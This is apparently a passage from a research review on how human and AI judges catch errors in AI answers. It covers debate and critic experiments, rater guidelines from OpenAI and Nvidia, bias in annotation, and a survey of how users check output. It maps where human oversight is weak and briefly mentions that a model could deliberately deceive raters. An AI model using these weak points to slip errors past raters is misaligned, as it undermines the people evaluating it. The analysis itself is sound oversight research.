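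Elasky and colleagues also let the AI choose its own answer. They had weaker models judge stronger ones on programming and logic problems, and a critic could agree or disagree with the proposed answer. In three of five pairs of models, the judges did better with a critic than when they heard only from the AI that proposed the answer. They accepted fewer wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected about as many right ones, so their sensitivity improved. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

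The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its objections. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the judges checked less once a critic had spoken and treated its disagreement more as evidence in itself. People may do the same, since they could feel less need to examine work that they know a critic has already examined. These experiments don't test that, because no human judge took part.

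In Carro and colleagues' experiments, AI judges also responded differently from people to the same kind of debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose significantly, from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a change that could be due to chance. Both started far above the human judges, probably because their training had covered many of the facts. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to adopt a false belief, its accuracy fell further after a debate, from 13% to 8%, whereas people with false beliefs became more accurate on average. But the model may have been following the instruction without holding the belief. Results from AI judges are therefore a poor guide to how a warning or a prior belief will affect a person.

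## What AI raters are told in practice and how people say they check

Developers improve chatbots partly with ratings from paid contractors, who score or compare answers without knowing which ones contain errors. The journalist Joseph Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, cites an internal document about OpenAI projects that can include more than ten thousand of these contractors. Because models learn from these ratings, the instructions contractors receive affect far more answers than the contractors read.

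### Truth and helpfulness in the InstructGPT guidelines

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on people's rankings of its answers. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the raters who produced the training data put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, OpenAI told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A helpful answer containing a false statement could therefore rank high in training and low in the evaluation, even if both sets of raters noticed the falsehood.

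The final guidelines made an exception for an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, as long as the task did not involve a high-stakes field such as medicine or law. They also listed several kinds of untruth, including summaries that add details missing from the source, answers that make up facts, and replies that go along with a false premise. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, for example, the model should say that she didn't. The excerpt in the paper includes no estimate of how common such errors are and no instruction for raters to look anything up.

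Under either ranking, a rater can notice an error and still prefer the answer that contains it, so their preference alone doesn't show whether they caught the error.

### More recent guidelines

The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert adapted part of OpenAI's guidelines for a simpler task, choosing between two answers on a scale from 1 to 8. His *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (2023) tells raters to prefer the answer they personally find more useful. They should watch for incomplete answers, answers that only promise to do the task, and answers that turn into an invented conversation, but the list doesn't include false statements. Raters who don't know the topic can do "some light research" or skip the task.

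*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes a public dataset from the chip company Nvidia, has much more detailed guidelines. Raters score each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness, clarity, complexity, length and overall helpfulness. They tick boxes for faults such as incorrect information or contradictions, then choose the better answer and explain why. They may use a search engine to check facts, but they don't have to. They must leave any links they used out of their explanations, so readers can't tell from the explanations who checked.

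Overall helpfulness comes first in the ranking, followed by correctness. The guidelines tell raters to consider how much an answer's errors matter rather than how many there are. For example, an answer that names the right winner of the Euro 2024 football tournament but gets the date and city wrong should rank above one that gets only the winner wrong. This is sensible, but it means the preferred answer contains two false statements. The tick boxes preserve that information, which a simple comparison would lose.

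Nvidia's raters skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, so their ratings are weak evidence of how well they would catch errors in those fields. Nvidia also trained an AI model to imitate the raters and instructed it in its prompt to score as strictly as possible. The guidelines for the human raters don't include this instruction. It may not have had much effect on the model, because training rewarded the model for matching the human scores.

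Some researchers ask much less of raters. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), four computer science students rated the quality of AI responses by fluency, relevance and substance, in that order. Relevance included whether a response "correctly" addressed the instruction, but factual accuracy was not a separate criterion. One of the test sets was NoveltyBench, so accuracy may have mattered less than in a test of factual answers.

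| Guidelines | Faults they name | Checking facts | What comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, final evaluations | Invented details, false facts, uncorrected false premises | No request | Usually truth and harmlessness |
| Lambert | Incomplete or off-task answers | Light research on unfamiliar topics, or skip | What the rater finds more useful |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Incorrect, missing or outdated information, contradictions and others | Optional web search | Overall helpfulness |
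| *Beyond Surface Alignment* | Grammatical errors, gibberish | No request | Fluency |

None of these instructions gives an error rate, so raters have to estimate how common errors are, mostly from the answers they see. The instructions also don't warn that a model might deceive raters deliberately. InstructGPT's and Nvidia's guidelines mention misleading information, but an answer can mislead people unintentionally.

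OpenAI's current guidelines are not public, but Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, describes leaked ones. Contractors read a real user's request, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique several responses. Under one guide, responses should give "helpful and accurate assistance" in a clear, natural and suitably warm style. Other documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic (less ready to flatter or agree with users) and to stop presenting itself as human. Such targeted instructions may help contractors catch the faults named, but they could also draw attention away from factual errors, depending on how the whole task is organised.

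### How instructions shape the labels

Examples in instructions can influence people more than their writers intend. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 datasets of test questions that online workers had written for AI models. On average, 73% of the sample questions in the instructions shared one word pattern, which also appeared in about 61% of the questions workers then wrote. In one dataset about the duration of events, every sample question contained the phrase "how long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions.

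Some of this repetition could come from the task itself, since "how long" is a natural way to ask about duration. But for two of the datasets, Parmar and colleagues compared instructions with and without examples. The usual patterns were much less common when workers saw no examples, so the examples probably caused part of the repetition.

These workers were writing questions, not judging answers, so the study doesn't show that examples change which errors raters catch. But examples might affect raters similarly. If guidelines illustrate "incorrect information" with wrong dates, raters might spot wrong dates quickly but fail to count a misleading omission as an error. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of raters the same definitions with different examples.

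The Nvidia dataset offers evidence from actual raters, though less direct. The guidelines for rating code drew attention to whether the code had enough explanatory comments, and 38% of the explanations for code preferences mentioned length or detail, compared with 31% for general questions. *HelpSteer3-Preference* attributes the difference to the guidelines, but code also differs from prose in ways that could affect what raters mention.

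Limiting the length of explanations can change what raters seem to care about. In an earlier Nvidia dataset without a limit, explanations were more than twice as long as in a newer dataset with one, and 68% contained words associated with correctness, compared with 49% in the newer dataset. Raters may have paid just as much attention to accuracy but had less room to mention it.

Giving raters a separate score for each quality doesn't guarantee that they will judge each one separately. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several anonymous AI models over three rounds. The evaluators often confused correctness with relevance, consistency and other criteria. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface features and accepted well-written wrong answers as credible. But the tasks and the evaluation forms both changed each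 round, so the study can't separate the effects of harder tasks, new forms and fatigue.

Other projects ask people to check an AI's judgement instead of making their own. In *Not What, But How* (2026), two annotators read AI responses along with labels that another AI had assigned, and marked each label as correct or incorrect. They were in a similar position to the FBI examiner who checked the Mayfield fingerprint knowing a colleague's conclusion. An annotator may accept a plausible label that they would not have chosen themselves. Having a second group label the same responses without seeing the AI's labels would show how often this happens.

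Projects often judge their guidelines by how well raters agree. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), which tests AI advice, two people recruited online scored 191 items after worked examples and a comprehension check. Their average scores agreed closely with those of the study's authors, at 0.82 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This is good evidence that outsiders can learn to apply the scoring rules as the authors do, but it doesn't show that the rules cover every important fault, because people who follow the same incomplete rules can agree perfectly while missing the same error.

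### Reviewers who check the raters

Companies also pay people to check the raters. According to Cox, OpenAI's contractors are not allowed to use AI for their ratings, and other contractors look for signs of AI use, such as repetitive words, certain punctuation and very fast work. Reviewers are instructed to judge the overall pattern and not to tell raters why they suspect them, because an explanation would make AI use easier to hide.

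Because of this secrecy, a rater can't easily rebut an accusation, and the reviewer may never find out that it was wrong. One contractor told Cox that when colleagues post an example and ask whether it is AI, "usually the answer is yes". Colleagues probably post only examples that already look suspicious, and the people who answer don't know for certain either. Like the police investigators discussed earlier, they could become more suspicious without becoming more accurate.

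Instructions also do little for raters who don't want to do the job well. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies admitted choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Someone who chooses at random has a sensitivity (d') of zero whatever guidelines they are given. If someone picks the worst response on purpose, instructions that help them recognise errors would make their ratings more harmful.

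### What people say about checking

Ordinary users get no guidelines beyond a short disclaimer, but many say they check the output anyway. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 people, representative of the US population in age, gender, race, region and income. The survey took place in May 2025, so the results describe experience with much older models than today's.

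Seventy percent said AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, 18% said rarely and 2% said never. People who used AI were about as aware of mistakes as people who didn't. Lack of awareness is therefore probably not the main reason people miss errors, although someone can know that AI makes mistakes and not think of it while reading a particular answer.

The survey also asked people to describe in their own words whether, why and how they check. Of the 890 people who gave usable answers, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do. A quarter mentioned comparing the output with other sources, such as a search engine or the links the AI had provided. Another 11% said they check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they know.

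Some people said they don't check because they use AI only for unimportant tasks. Others use it to save time and see checking as an extra step. A few had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the answers. That could be reasonable if the system is reliable, but they could judge its reliability only by the errors they had noticed.

These reports can't show what share of the errors people catch, because people can't report the errors they missed and nobody knows how many the answers contained. Someone who investigates only suspicious answers may find every error in them and conclude that the method works, while accepting every error that looked convincing. Kelley and colleagues point out the same risk.

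The survey may also overstate how often people check. Respondents had just answered questions about how often AI makes mistakes and what kinds it makes, which could have reminded them of times when they checked or made them embarrassed to admit that they don't. "Checking" can also mean anything from rereading an answer to looking up its sources. But the 25% who mentioned other sources may be an underestimate, because many people gave short answers and the survey did not ask about each method separately.

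Kelley and colleagues also asked people to highlight phrases they liked or disliked in sample messages. "Verify the results" received about four positive marks per negative one, compared with 1.5 for a statement that AI can make mistakes. The researchers, who work for Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, recommend specific advice on checking over vague, repeated warnings, and some respondents wanted to know exactly how to check. But the messages people prefer aren't necessarily the ones that help them find errors, and the general warning in Nahar and colleagues' experiment did improve detection.

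### One queue of 1,000 answers

The downside of changing instructions depends heavily on how rare errors are. Suppose raters check 1,000 answers, 20 of which are flawed, and perform like the three reviewers in the first section.

| Rater | Flaws caught | Sound answers flagged | Total flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwarned | 10 | 98 | 108 | 9% |
| Readier to flag | about 14 | about 216 | about 230 | 6% |
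| Better at telling them apart | about 14 | 98 | about 112 | 12% |

The rater who flags more readily catches about four more flaws than the unwarned one but raises about 118 more false alarms, or 31 for each extra flaw. If someone spends five minutes on every flagged answer, the total time rises from 9 hours to 19, whereas the better rater adds only about 20 minutes. Flagging more readily is worthwhile if missing a flaw is more than 31 times as bad as a false alarm, which might be true of advice about drug doses but probably not of restaurant recommendations.

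This trade-off largely disappears when raters compare two answers. If one answer is flawed and the other is sound but they are otherwise equally good, a rater who prefers whichever seems less wrong will choose the sound one with probability Φ(d'/√2), the same formula as for a judge who hears two arguments. The probability is 82% for both the unwarned rater and the one who is readier to flag, and 90% for the better rater. Being readier to flag errors has no effect because the rater has to choose one answer. But raters can't find an error that both answers share just by comparing them, and raters who put helpfulness first may knowingly choose the flawed answer.

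**A general warning** has the most direct evidence from people who judge AI output. The improvement Nahar and colleagues found would mean catching about nine flaws in this queue instead of seven. However, two-thirds of the answers in their experiment were false, and the participants were not professional raters.

A targeted instruction can have a larger effect, as the security prompts in code review did, but it may also distract raters from other errors. Suppose 5 of the 20 flaws are of the named kind. If the instruction raises detection of these from 50% to 90% but lowers detection of the others from 50% to 35%, the total caught falls on average from 10 to 9.75. A test containing only the named kind would still show a large improvement. Descriptions of an AI's weak points and lists of questions to research did little or nothing to improve overall accuracy among people who judged AI output.

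**Planted errors with feedback** resemble a practice described in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026), in which annotation projects have new annotators label documents with known answers. If the annotators don't agree with those answers often enough, the project retrains them or, preferably, clarifies the guidelines. This tests people before they start, whereas planted errors could continue throughout their work. The evidence that planted errors with feedback would help comes from visual search, where feedback on frequent targets made people more willing to report rare ones later. The most likely result for AI raters is therefore closer to the second row of the table than the third, unless the feedback also teaches them to recognise errors they had not understood.

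A company could at least measure its raters' performance by planting errors, but it would need to plant many. If a rater catches 10 of 20, the true hit rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 70%, so the test can't distinguish the unwarned rater from either of the others. If the rater catches 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40–60%.

**Separate passes for separate kinds of error** might help, because the proofreading experiments showed that people read differently depending on the kind of error they are looking for. *Not What, But How* gave annotators a separate sheet for each characteristic, but did not test whether this improved their judgements. More passes create more chances for false alarms. Suppose raters read the queue once for factual errors and once for errors in reasoning. If each pass catches 69% of its own kind of flaw and wrongly flags 10% of sound answers, independently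 of the other, the two passes will catch about 14 flaws but wrongly flag about 186 sound answers. To keep false alarms at 98, each pass could wrongly flag only about 5% of sound answers.

| Measure | Evidence from people who judge AI output | Evidence from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | Tested on volunteers, with mixed results | Often a shift in criterion in lie detection |
| Targeted instruction | Partly tested, with little overall gain | Many more planted flaws found in code review |
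| Planted errors with feedback | Effect inferred, not tested | More rare targets found in visual search and simulated baggage screening |
| Separate passes | Effect inferred, not tested | Different reading patterns in proofreading |
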